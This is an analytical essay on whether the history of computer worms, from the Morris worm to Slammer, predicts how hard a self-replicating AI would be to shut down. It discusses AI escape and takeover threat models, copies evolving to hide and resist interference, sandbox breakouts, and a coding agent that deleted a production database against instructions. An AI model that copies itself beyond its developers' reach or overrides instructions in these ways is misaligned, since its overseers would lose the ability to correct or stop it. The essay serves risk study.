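# Worms and botnets that escaped their authors' control as evidence about uncontainable AI

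## What self-propagating software is and why it is compared with AI

Self-propagating software copies itself to other machines without a person starting each copy. Most of it is malware, which is software written to work against the owner of the machine it runs on, though a few of the best-known cases began as experiments. Once copies are running on thousands of other people's computers, the author may be unable to stop them, and the owners may not know they are there. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) look at these programs because AI systems are also software, and the history of worms is one of the few long records of software that people released and then could not take back.

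### How an infection passes between machines

A computer worm, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, define it, is malware that moves through a network by leaving a fresh copy of itself on each computer it reaches. It is a complete program in its own right. A virus, in the strict sense, is a piece of code that inserts itself into some other program or document and runs when somebody opens that file, so it travels at the pace at which people share files. (Newspapers use "virus" for nearly anything harmful.)

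A worm often enters a machine through a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the machine do something its owner never allowed. The remedy is a patch, a corrected version of the program, which fixes the mistake only on machines where somebody installs it.

Suppose an office has two computers and a worm is already running on the first. The worm sends a connection request to one network address after another. The second computer answers because its file-sharing program accepts requests from colleagues. That program has a vulnerability. It reserves memory for a short message but never checks the length of what arrives. The worm sends a message that is too long, the surplus overwrites memory that controls what the computer does next, and the computer runs a few lines of code that came with the message. Those lines fetch the rest of the worm from the first computer and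 start it. Seconds later, without anyone clicking on anything, the second computer is sending out connection requests too. If the office had installed the patch for this vulnerability, the program would have rejected the long message and the second computer would not have been infected.

None of these steps requires the author, but many authors stay in contact with the machines they infect. An infected computer that also reports to a server and waits for instructions has joined a botnet, a set of infected machines that take orders from one operator. The servers, domain names or machine-to-machine links that carry the orders are the command channel. An author who built one can in principle tell every copy to delete itself, and defenders who capture it can cut the operator off. If a worm has no command channel, neither option is available.

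Guan and colleagues point out that each additional machine a worm infects costs the attacker close to nothing. They also note that a traditional worm can exploit only a fixed set of vulnerabilities that its author chose in advance, and that patching that set has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. This defense depends on people installing the patches. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a patch had been available for months.

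### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on two rates. The first, *b*, is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per day. The second, *r*, is the fraction of infected machines that people clean, scrap or disconnect per day. If the worm occupies *I* machines today, it will occupy *I* × (1 + *b* − *r*) tomorrow. A copy lasts 1/*r* days on average, so it produces an average of *b*/*r* successors before somebody removes it. The population grows if *b*/*r* is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Epidemiologists call the same ratio for a disease its reproduction number.

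With invented figures of 1,000 infected machines, *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the sums run like this:

1. On the first day the worm gains 300 machines and loses 100, which leaves 1,200.
2. Each copy produces 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 successors, so the worm grows.
3. After ten days it occupies 1,000 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 6,200 machines.
4. A patch then goes out and *b* falls to 0.05, which gives 0.5 successors per copy.
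5. The population now shrinks by 5% a day and takes about 170 days to fall to a single machine.

The number of infected machines rises for ten days and then takes almost six months to fall. Even if everyone installed a perfect patch at once, bringing *b* to zero, cleaning the last machine would take about 83 days, because owners remove only a tenth of the copies each day. If they removed 1% a day, it would take about 870 days. Once new infections stop, the speed of the clean-up depends only on the removal rate, which in turn depends on owners who mostly don't know anything is wrong. The standard example is the slow clean-up of the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008.

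The formula doesn't account for a real worm running out of targets. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines it has already infected, so *b* falls. But if owners clean their machines without patching them, those machines can be infected again. The infected share of all vulnerable machines then settles at 1 − *r*/*b*, using the original value of *b*. With the figures above, that share is two thirds, so cleaning at that pace never ends the outbreak.

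### The argument from worms to AI

*Un-unpluggability*, an essay on what makes systems hard to shut down, reports that British Foreign Office officials asked its author roughly whether we could just unplug a dangerous AI. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's blunt reply to such questions: "You have a computer virus, you don't like it. Turn it off!" He then issues the same challenge about the Bitcoin network.

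The argument starts from the premise that a program running as many copies on machines with many owners has no off switch. People have already made such programs, sometimes without meaning to cause harm, and could not withdraw them; the Morris worm of 1988 is the usual first example. An AI model is also software, and its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, can be copied like any other file. The conclusion is that an AI system that got copies of itself running on enough outside machines would be at least as hard to withdraw as a worm, and harder if it could also change its methods when defenders responded, which the old worms could not do.

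Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, take this furthest. They argue that once an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers and monitoring access to the model stop working as safeguards. They also expect the copies to evolve, because those that hide better, earn money more efficiently or resist interference will displace the rest. They say the result could be a permanent loss of human control. In the arithmetic above, a patch lowers *b* for a traditional worm and keeps it down, but an adaptive program could find another way in and raise it again. Guan and colleagues also argue that a patch closes only one of the paths an AI-driven worm might try.

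*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes two threats that the argument from worms to AI tends to conflate. In the first, a person deliberately releases an AI system that spreads. In the second, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) starts copying itself on its own initiative. Every recorded worm had a human author who built it to copy itself. The history of worms can therefore help us understand what happens after a program has spread, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely an AI system is to start copying itself on its own initiative.

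Sceptics first object that capable AI models are much larger than worms. A typical worm takes up a few megabytes at most and runs unnoticed on ordinary computers. DeepSeek-R1, an openly downloadable model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips working together. Few machines can run such a model, and their owners monitor how the chips are used. How much protection this gives depends on how small a capable model can be. The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built for their experiments used a model that fits on a single graphics chip.

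The world has also lived with worms quite well. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the damage from cybercrime and malware at trillions of dollars a year but still calls it "largely manageable", because defenders keep finding and patching vulnerabilities. Sceptics can also point to AI incidents that ended quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it. That case is reassuring, but an agent in its developer's sandbox is easier to stop than a worm because it still depends on machines that the developer can switch off.

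### Predicting something that has not happened

The two sides disagree about how likely it is that people will permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down an AI system. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. Sourbut sorts rogue AI activity into four types. Two have already occurred, with AI systems breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of their own confinement. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of organisations from the inside, were still hypothetical in October 2026. Developers have not been good at predicting even the milder events. After several break-ins by its own systems, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

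One standard way to forecast an unfamiliar event is to look at how similar cases turned out. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For an AI system, singular information includes its size, its skills and its developer's security. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information even when they have it, which is why scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite having missed many deadlines. A late delivery, a strike or freak weather would each delay a building's opening. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large.

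Kahneman and Tversky proposed an "external approach" as a correction, which later writers call the outside view. The forecaster asks how long similar projects usually last instead of imagining how this one might go wrong. A developer who lists the reasons why an AI model cannot escape is taking the inside view, reasoning from the details of one case, and so is a critic who describes step by step how it would escape.

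Their procedure starts with a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. The forecaster estimates the average and spread of outcomes in that class, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, and judges how accurately such guesses have predicted outcomes before. The forecaster then moves the guess towards the class average, and moves it further if past guesses were less accurate. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

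Nobody has a track record of predicting AI escapes. If predictability is close to zero, the formula gives a result close to the class average whatever the expert's intuition was, so the result depends almost entirely on which class is chosen.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure and that it will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond anything already observed. They argued in its defence that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by raising many false alarms, which is a bad trade-off in most situations. A permanent loss of control over an AI system may be an exception, because many false alarms could be worth tolerating if a single miss is irreversible. That is a reason to take precautions at a lower probability, but it doesn't justify reporting a higher probability.

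They also found that people give ranges that are far too narrow. Ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time typically missed it more than a quarter of the time, and there was some evidence that people who knew less about the subject made larger errors. It is probably worth asking how anyone who offers a narrow range for AI escape arrived at it.

### Which past cases count as similar

The publisher could compare the new book with others by the same author, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but groups books that have little in common, while the narrowest fits well but may contain only four titles. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing about the event determines which class is right. The usual modern statement is a 2007 paper by the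 philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem arises in some form under every major account of what probability is, not only those that define it as a frequency.

More data and better statistics are of limited help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, such as a lender scoring thousands of applicants, but cannot solve it for an individual case. If so, they could not solve it for the first AI system to escape permanently.

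A self-propagating AI would belong to several reference classes, and a forecaster's starting estimate of the chance that it escapes for good could be near zero or near certainty depending on which one they pick. Among worms that reached many thousands of machines, it is hard to find one that its author brought back under control. Among all self-copying programs, a great many presumably infected a handful of computers and vanished. Among the AI agents that had broken out of confinement by the autumn of 2026, none had escaped for good. *Un-unpluggability* compares replicating software with endemic diseases and established invasive species, which people mostly learn to live with.

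Kahneman and Tversky partly got around this problem by changing the quantity being predicted. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated technology projects overran their budgets are easier to compare than their development costs. There are no past cases from which to predict whether an AI system will escape, but we can ask how often anyone managed to remove a program that had got beyond its author's control, and how long that took. Defenders measured some of those cases closely. The answers will still depend on how "beyond control" is defined, because a worm that its author abandoned after a week and a botnet that returned after the police seized its servers are not obviously examples of the same thing.

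## Deciding what counts as escape, recall and eradication

People who say that a program "escaped control" may mean any of at least four things:

1. It spread further than its authors intended.
2. Its authors could not recall it, because they had no way to stop every running copy.
3. Defenders could not neutralise it, so copies went on receiving orders or doing harm.
4. Defenders could not eradicate it, and some copies kept running whatever anyone did.

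A program can meet the last item on the list without meeting the first. Suppose a criminal builds a botnet to infect as many computers as possible, and it infects two million. It has spread as intended, and its owner could delete every copy with one command, yet defenders may be unable to neutralise or eradicate it. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, spread beyond its targets. Defenders largely cut the Conficker worm off from its authors but did not eradicate it. Depending on which item they count as escape, two people could go through the same worms and disagree about whether most of them escaped or hardly any did.

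Public health had the same trouble with the word "eradication", which some authors used for the extinction of a pathogen and others for an end to transmission in one area. A 1997 workshop settled on a hierarchy of terms, which Dowdle sets out in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level, and elimination brings it to zero in one region. Both last only while people keep up the measures that achieved them. Eradication brings the disease to zero worldwide and permanently, so the measures can stop. Extinction means the pathogen no longer exists, even in a laboratory. Smallpox meets the definition of eradication, but Dowdle had no example of extinction.

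Whether the measures can stop is a useful question for software too. Defenders often neutralise a worm by taking over the internet addresses that its copies contact for instructions. They then have to hold those addresses for as long as infected machines remain, so they have achieved what Dowdle calls control.

Writers on AI have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complains that even people who discuss it at length do not first define control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".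 Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a coding system that had wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The incident arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, but it does not count under the report's, because regaining control was simple.

None of the four listed events happened in that incident, because the system never spread. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, under which developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. That could happen to a model that never leaves its developer's servers. Worms are evidence about copies running on other people's machines, so a rate calculated from them doesn't measure loss of control in this broader sense.

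### The Xerox PARC worm

In one early case, a program escaped its authors' control and they recovered it the next day. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network and many sat idle at night. The worm ran one job on several of these machines at once, with a copy called a segment on each. To add a machine, a segment checked the network addresses in order for an idle computer, which restarted on request and loaded the worm from that segment. The segments exchanged regular status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others added a replacement.

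This worm was relatively unintrusive because an Alto's design gave outsiders no way to take over a running program, and the researchers left out any code that could write to a disk.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to exercise the mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted a machine's usual memory test, the worm soon loaded itself there and crashed the machine again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines. Every new segment would then crash on starting, and the worm, always short of segments, would keep trying to start more. They could not tell which computers in the large building still held live segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

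They had built in an emergency stop because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program sent a packet across the network that stopped every running segment. About 100 crashed Altos remained, and somebody had to restart each one in person because it couldn't be done over the network.

So only the first of the four events occurred. The recall worked because the live segments could still recognise the stop packet. If the corruption had damaged that part of the program, the researchers would have had to go from room to room to stop it. Any recall that depends on the program responding to a command has this weakness.

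A worm of this kind could also outgrow its limits without being corrupted. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the middle of the cable, each segment treats the other as failed and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms. The researchers later wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program to shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set size. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

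Creeper doesn't belong in a count of escapes, although popular histories tend to start with it. It was a 1971 program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson, who wrote a version that copied itself, said that Creeper could have visited no more than 28 machines, that their operators were collaborators in the project, and that it never caused unintended problems.

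Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which moved through the network shutting down copies of Creeper. Its difficulty was "knowing when its job was finished". The network had 28 or so known machines, so Reaper could keep a list and visit them all. Nobody has such a list for the internet, where a claim of eradication usually means that people have stopped seeing the program.

### A recording sheet

Filling in the same eight entries for every case keeps the four events apart. The right-hand column does this for the Xerox worm.

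| Entry | What to write down | Xerox PARC worm |
|---|---|---|
| Intended spread | Which machines, or how many, the authors meant to reach | "A small number of machines"; no figure |
| Authors' means of recall | Any stop order, expiry date or command channel, and whether it worked | A stop packet, which worked |
| Peak size | The most machines running the program at one time | Unknown; about 100 machines crashed |
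| Time to neutralisation | How long until the program could no longer receive orders or do harm | Not recorded; it ran overnight and the authors found the damage next morning |
| Time to 90% and 99% removal | How long until a tenth, then a hundredth, of the peak remained | Not recorded; all live copies stopped together |
| Residual population | Machines still infected after neutralisation, as a number with a date | None |
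| Harm after neutralisation | Damage that continued or came later | About 100 machines to restart by hand |
| Quality of the count | Who counted, what they counted and how | A round figure from the authors, for crashed machines only |

Even in this well-described case, the number of live copies at any one moment is uncertain. It may have been far below 100, because a crashed Alto was no longer running the worm. Counts of later worms are also uncertain, because defenders often see network addresses rather than machines. Many machines can share one address, and one machine can use several addresses in a week.

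Unknown entries should stay unknown, because a guess will probably lean towards what the person filling in the sheet already believed about worms. A program that was still running when observers stopped looking gets an entry such as "more than six years". Statisticians call these censored cases. They tend to be the slow ones, so dropping them would make removal look faster than it was.

### Thresholds and clocks

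"It took three months to remove" means little until someone says how much was removed and when the three months began. Take the invented worm whose numbers grew by 20% a day to a peak of about 6,200 machines and then fell by 5% a day. Suppose that it started from a single machine and that defenders noticed it at 1,000 machines, ten days before the peak. Growing from one machine to 1,000 would have taken 38 days. Its removal times are then:

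| Clock starts at | 90% removal | 99% removal |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 93 days | 138 days |
| Discovery | 55 days | 100 days |
| Peak | 45 days | 90 days |

Measuring from release covers the whole time the program was at large, but authors seldom announce a release, so investigators have to infer the date. Measuring from discovery shows how quickly defenders worked. It also overstates their performance, because a worm that nobody noticed for two years gets the same score as one caught on the first day. The peak is the best starting point for comparing clean-ups because the population is still growing until then, though people can identify the peak only afterwards. The sheet should record all three dates where they exist.

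Two removal thresholds are better than one because together they show whether the clean-up slowed down. If owners remove a constant fraction of copies each day, every tenfold reduction takes equally long, so 99% removal takes twice as long as 90%. If 99% removal instead takes five times as long as 90%, the last copies were removed more slowly, and a forecast from the early months would have greatly underestimated the time needed.

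A percentage also doesn't show how many machines are involved. One per cent of the Xerox worm's 100 machines is one computer, while 1% of ten million is 100,000, which is still a large botnet. Public health programmes face the same problem. The Carter Center gives leprosy as an example of a disease that no longer counts as a public health problem once it falls below one case per 10,000 people, a level it describes as arbitrary. A country of 50 million could meet that standard with almost 5,000 cases, but an arbitrary threshold is workable as long as everybody can see what it is.

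Neutralisation also needs a threshold, which should be a length of time. Botnet operators sometimes regain control of infected machines after defenders have cut them off, so it is safer to call a botnet neutralised only after, say, six months without a successful order from its operators.

### Whether a harmless surviving copy counts

An AI system might copy itself to 5,000 servers, and defenders might find all but 40 of the copies, which survive but do no damage. Whether to count this as an irrecoverable loss of control is the choice of definition that matters most for AI, because counting such cases could make a rare event common.

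There is a good case that an AI system shouldn't count as irrecoverable just because copies survive beyond its developers' reach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that some self-replicating AI systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. If surviving copies were enough, DeepSeek-R1 and all other openly downloadable models would have become irrecoverable soon after release, since their developers cannot delete files from other people's disks. A category that broad would tell us very little about catastrophe. Similarly, smallpox counts as eradicated under Dowdle's definitions, although laboratories still hold the virus.

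California's legislators also made harm the test for some incidents. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's AI safety law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. Forty idle copies would not meet the death-or-injury condition, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might apply.

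Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and by persistence, which they define as the difficulty of interrupting the harm. Idle copies do no harm, so there is nothing to interrupt. But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales, having found only 12 scenarios in the literature concrete enough to cost. This is a weakness because a program that is very hard to remove but causes little damage would score low on persistence, and such programs are the kind of case in dispute.

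The opposing argument is that harmless copies may not stay harmless. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the threat itself. His containment is close to what neutralisation means for worms. He accepts that copies may survive containment, but warns that dormant ones could start up again once people relax the measures, restoring the original threat. Keeping the measures in place indefinitely would avoid this, but would be enormously disruptive if they include shutting down networks.

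Barnett adds that people could modify a model that is not dangerous today into one that is. Anyone who holds an AI model's weights can train them further, whereas an old worm has a fixed set of attacks. Defenders also could not easily confirm that only 40 copies were left, because training alone scatters copies of a model across many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Even smallpox is a cautionary example, because the last person to die of it, in 1978, caught it after natural transmission had ended and worked in a building in Birmingham that housed a smallpox laboratory.

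*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that copying a model's weights out of a laboratory may not amount to an escape by the original agent, because the copy may be a separate agent. That distinction matters for motive and liability, but defenders trying to clear servers can ignore it. They can count running copies and record stored files separately.

A sensible rule is to record any running survivor as a failure of eradication, and then to ask why it is harmless. If it can't do damage, and nobody could easily give it that ability, defenders can stop worrying about it, as they can with a worm whose targets have all gone. If it is harmless only because people are holding it back, the case is still open, and calling it recovered assumes they can keep doing so. Many surviving copies of a capable AI model would probably belong in the second group, whereas a lot of old worms belong in the first.

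## The Morris worm and other worms that spread within hours

Robert Morris lost control of his worm within hours of releasing it in 1988 and had no way to stop it. But administrators had cleared it from most sites two days later, so it is much better evidence that a program can escape its author's control than that nobody can remove it.

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers and mainly served researchers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his criminal conviction, he wanted to show how poor the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. To disguise its origin, he released it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

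*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) objected to guessing at Morris's motive before he had made any statement. The code did no deliberate damage, but it had no mechanism to halt its spread, and starting it took such complicated instructions that Spafford thought an accidental release unlikely. Either way, Morris wanted the worm to reach many machines, and his mistake concerned the number of copies on each one.

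### Four ways in and one bad ratio

The worm ran on only two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, and only if they used a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It had four ways in:

- A mail program had a debugging feature that let an outsider send commands in place of an address.
- A program that answered queries about users never checked how long a query was, the same flaw as in the office example earlier.
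- Many people had passwords that the worm could guess from their names or from a list of common words.
- Some machines kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.

If a new copy of the Morris worm found another copy already running on the same machine, the two drew random numbers and the loser was supposed to exit. Morris worried that administrators would exploit this by setting their machines to signal falsely that they already had the worm. According to the Second Circuit, he therefore made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that signal. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989), which is based on code that programmers reconstructed from captured copies, describes a slightly different rule, in which one new copy in seven skipped the check and could never lose the draw. Under either rule, about a seventh of new copies stayed even if the machine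 was already infected.

Whether one permanent copy in seven is too many depends on how often copies arrive. Shutting a machine down killed every copy on it, and according to the court, machines were routinely shut down every week or two. If one new copy had arrived each day, a machine would have gained about one permanent extra copy a week, which few people would have noticed. But Spafford reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have been running by 7:30. At that rate, Morris would have needed a ratio of about one in 5,000 to limit the machine to one extra copy a week.

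A better ratio might not have been enough. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that copies could also fail the check and become permanent if several arrived within seconds of each other or if the machine was slow. Extra copies slowed the machine, which caused more copies to fail the check. Copies selected to exit kept guessing passwords for a while first. New copies also had no record of where the worm had already been, so they attacked the machines they had just come from.

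Seeley gives a timeline for the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. Its load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. The load reached 5 about half an hour after the worm got in, and after 77 minutes the machine hit its limit of 100 running programs and became unusable. An administrator killed the copies, and 21 minutes later the load was 27. After a shutdown and restart, the load reached 37 within about half an hour, although the administrator was killing copies continuously.

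### The warning that came too late

Unlike the researchers at Xerox, who had a stop packet, Morris had no way to send commands to his worm, so he could only tell other people how to stop it. He apparently meant one routine in the worm to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a bug kept it from sending anything, and administrators there never found a program listening for it.

Morris contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 on Thursday morning, about ten hours after the release. It said that a virus might be loose and gave three steps for stopping it. The advice was good, and one step dealt with the flaw in the user-query program, which none of the defenders seem to have understood at that point. Nobody posted a detailed description of that flaw until about 7:20 that evening, so prompt delivery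 of Sudduth's message could have saved the defenders most of a day.

The message reached a relay machine at 3:47 a.m. and got stuck there. The court says that the route was clogged, and Seeley says more specifically that the relay was down because its operators were fighting the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, but the mail header they reproduce shows that the next machine received the message almost 47 hours later, early on Saturday. By then most sites no longer needed it.

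Other warnings had the same problem. Many sites cut off their mail as soon as they learned that the worm used it. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the fixes were being sent by mail. An alert that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. If an author can recall a program only by sending a message over the network it has affected, the message may not arrive in time.

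### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, gives "up to 6,000" but adds that there was no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It traces the figure to MIT, where somebody had estimated that 10% of the machines were infected.

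Eichin and Rochlis of MIT explain how reporters arrived at the figure of 6,000 infected machines. On Thursday night a television crew interviewed two of their colleagues, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. The 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters took 10% of 60,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

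One campus was a poor basis for the calculation because infection rates varied so much between sites. The worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania, but none were susceptible. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. A Stanford researcher reported that it had reached most of the campus's 2,500 or so Unix machines.

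A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections, and Spafford put the share infected at less than 5%, or under 3,000 machines. If the Stanford report was right, that campus alone had over 1,250, which makes the bottom of the Harvard range look too low. The evidence probably doesn't support a range narrower than 1,000 to 6,000. This range counts every machine the worm ever infected, so the number infected at any one time was presumably lower.

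### Why most sites were clear in two days

Hoy and colleagues report that most sites had eliminated the worm by Friday evening, after two days of clean-up. Traffic was close to normal by the following Tuesday. Network monitors recorded occasional infection attempts until early December, so it took about a month to clear the last known copy. Nobody recorded how many machines were involved in between.

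The internet was small enough that a few hundred groups of administrators could deal with most of the problem. Its 60,000 computers sat on about 500 networks, and a single site such as Berkeley might run 2,000 of those computers.

Many of those administrators also knew each other. Programmers at Berkeley posted a partial fix before 6 a.m. on Thursday and released patches for both software flaws by that night. A mailing list that Spafford started eventually had over 300 recipients. Experts who met the following week credited the outbreak's quick end almost entirely to this informal network. But Hoy and colleagues found that many system managers elsewhere lacked the skills to apply the fixes. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting instructions and struggled to tell which to trust.

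The worm was also easy to remove from any one machine. It stayed in memory and deleted its files from the disk, so a restart got rid of it. But neighbouring machines reinfected the restarted one within minutes unless somebody had first patched or disconnected it.

Once every machine had the patches, routine shutdowns every week or two would have removed the worm even if nobody had looked for it. The attempts that monitors recorded in December therefore probably came from unpatched machines. More than a month after the worm's release, several vendors reportedly still hadn't supplied patches.

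The most important reason experts removed the worm in two days may be that it was making their computers unusable, which was hard to miss. Eichin and Rochlis regard the reinfection flaws as critical to the worm's failure, because they overloaded machines and so alerted the owners. Computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks. The two-day removal is therefore poor evidence that experts would remove a less noticeable program as quickly.

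The disruption continued after the worm was removed. According to *The Morris Worm*, an anniversary article by the FBI, some institutions stayed off the network for as long as a week. Spafford knew of sites that were still disconnected after three weeks because they doubted that their systems were secure.

### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

By 2001 the internet was much larger, and researchers had better ways to count infections. They could monitor blocks of unused addresses, where a connection request usually comes from an infected machine trying addresses at random.

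The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, analysed 45 days of data and found that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. CAIDA (2001), the measurement group behind the work, put the peak at over 2,000 new machines a minute. Growing from one machine to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, so the average doubling took no more than about 45 minutes. The early doublings must have been quicker, and the usual figure for the doubling time is 37 minutes.

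Like the Morris worm, Code Red stayed in memory and did not survive a restart. Its unidentified authors programmed it to spread until the 19th of the month, then attack the White House website, and later go quiet. It began spreading again on 1 August, so the quiet in late July did not mean it had been beaten. The owners of infected machines were also much harder to reach than in 1988, because only 43% of the machines were in the United States and no mailing list of experts could have covered the rest.

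Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It spread so fast because each copy sent itself to new addresses without waiting for replies, as quickly as the infected machine's processor and connection allowed.

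When Moore, Paxson and colleagues announced that analysis, they reported that Slammer had infected at least 75,000 machines and "probably considerably more". Two bugs in how the worm picked addresses made the true number hard to estimate. If the doubling had continued at full speed, Slammer would have reached 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. It took longer because the copies clogged the networks they were using and ran short of new targets.

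The year before Slammer appeared, *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) warned that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that Slammer spread too quickly for any human response to matter. The worm carried no destructive instructions, and the disruption came from the traffic it generated. Slammer too existed only in memory, and network operators could block it by discarding one easily recognised type of packet, but monitors were still detecting its packets years later.

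Witty, in March 2004, attacked security products made by a single company, Internet Security Systems. It is usually estimated to have infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within an hour. It also stayed in memory, but it wrote random data over its host's disk and so gradually destroyed the machines it ran on. A worm like that has a high removal rate whatever defenders do, because infected machines stop working even if nobody repairs them.

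The recording sheet looks like this for the four worms:

| Entry | Morris (1988) | Code Red (2001) | Slammer (2003) | Witty (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended spread | Wide but unnoticed; no number | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Authors' means of recall | None; a warning by mail came about two days late | No known stop order; a timetable paused it | None known | None known |
| Peak size | Unknown; 1,000 to 6,000 infected in total | Unknown; over 359,000 infected in total | Unknown; at least 75,000 infected in total | Unknown; about 12,000 infected in total |
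| Time to neutralisation | About two days at most sites | No figure; paused in July, resumed in August | No figure | No figure |
| Time to 90% and 99% removal | Not recorded | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Residual population | A few copies until early December; no number | No figure | Some copies for years; no number | No figure |
| Harm after neutralisation | Some sites offline for over three weeks | No figure | No figure | Damaged disks |
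| Quality of the count | Poor; the 6,000 began as a guess about one campus | Good; measured from network traffic | A measured minimum | Fair; estimated from network traffic |

### Speed and difficulty of removal

None of the four worms had a working means of recall, though only Morris is known to have tried to stop his. Slammer's early doubling time was several hundred times shorter than Code Red's, so *b*, the rate of new infections, was several hundred times higher. But once new infections stop, how long a worm survives depends only on the removal rate, *r*, so a worm that takes a year to spread could last decades longer than one that infects the world in ten minutes.

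A worm's speed still greatly affects how much harm it does. Defenders had most of a day to limit Code Red's first wave, but Slammer left them almost no time, so they could only clean up afterwards. A fast worm can also infect machines that their owners would have patched the following week.

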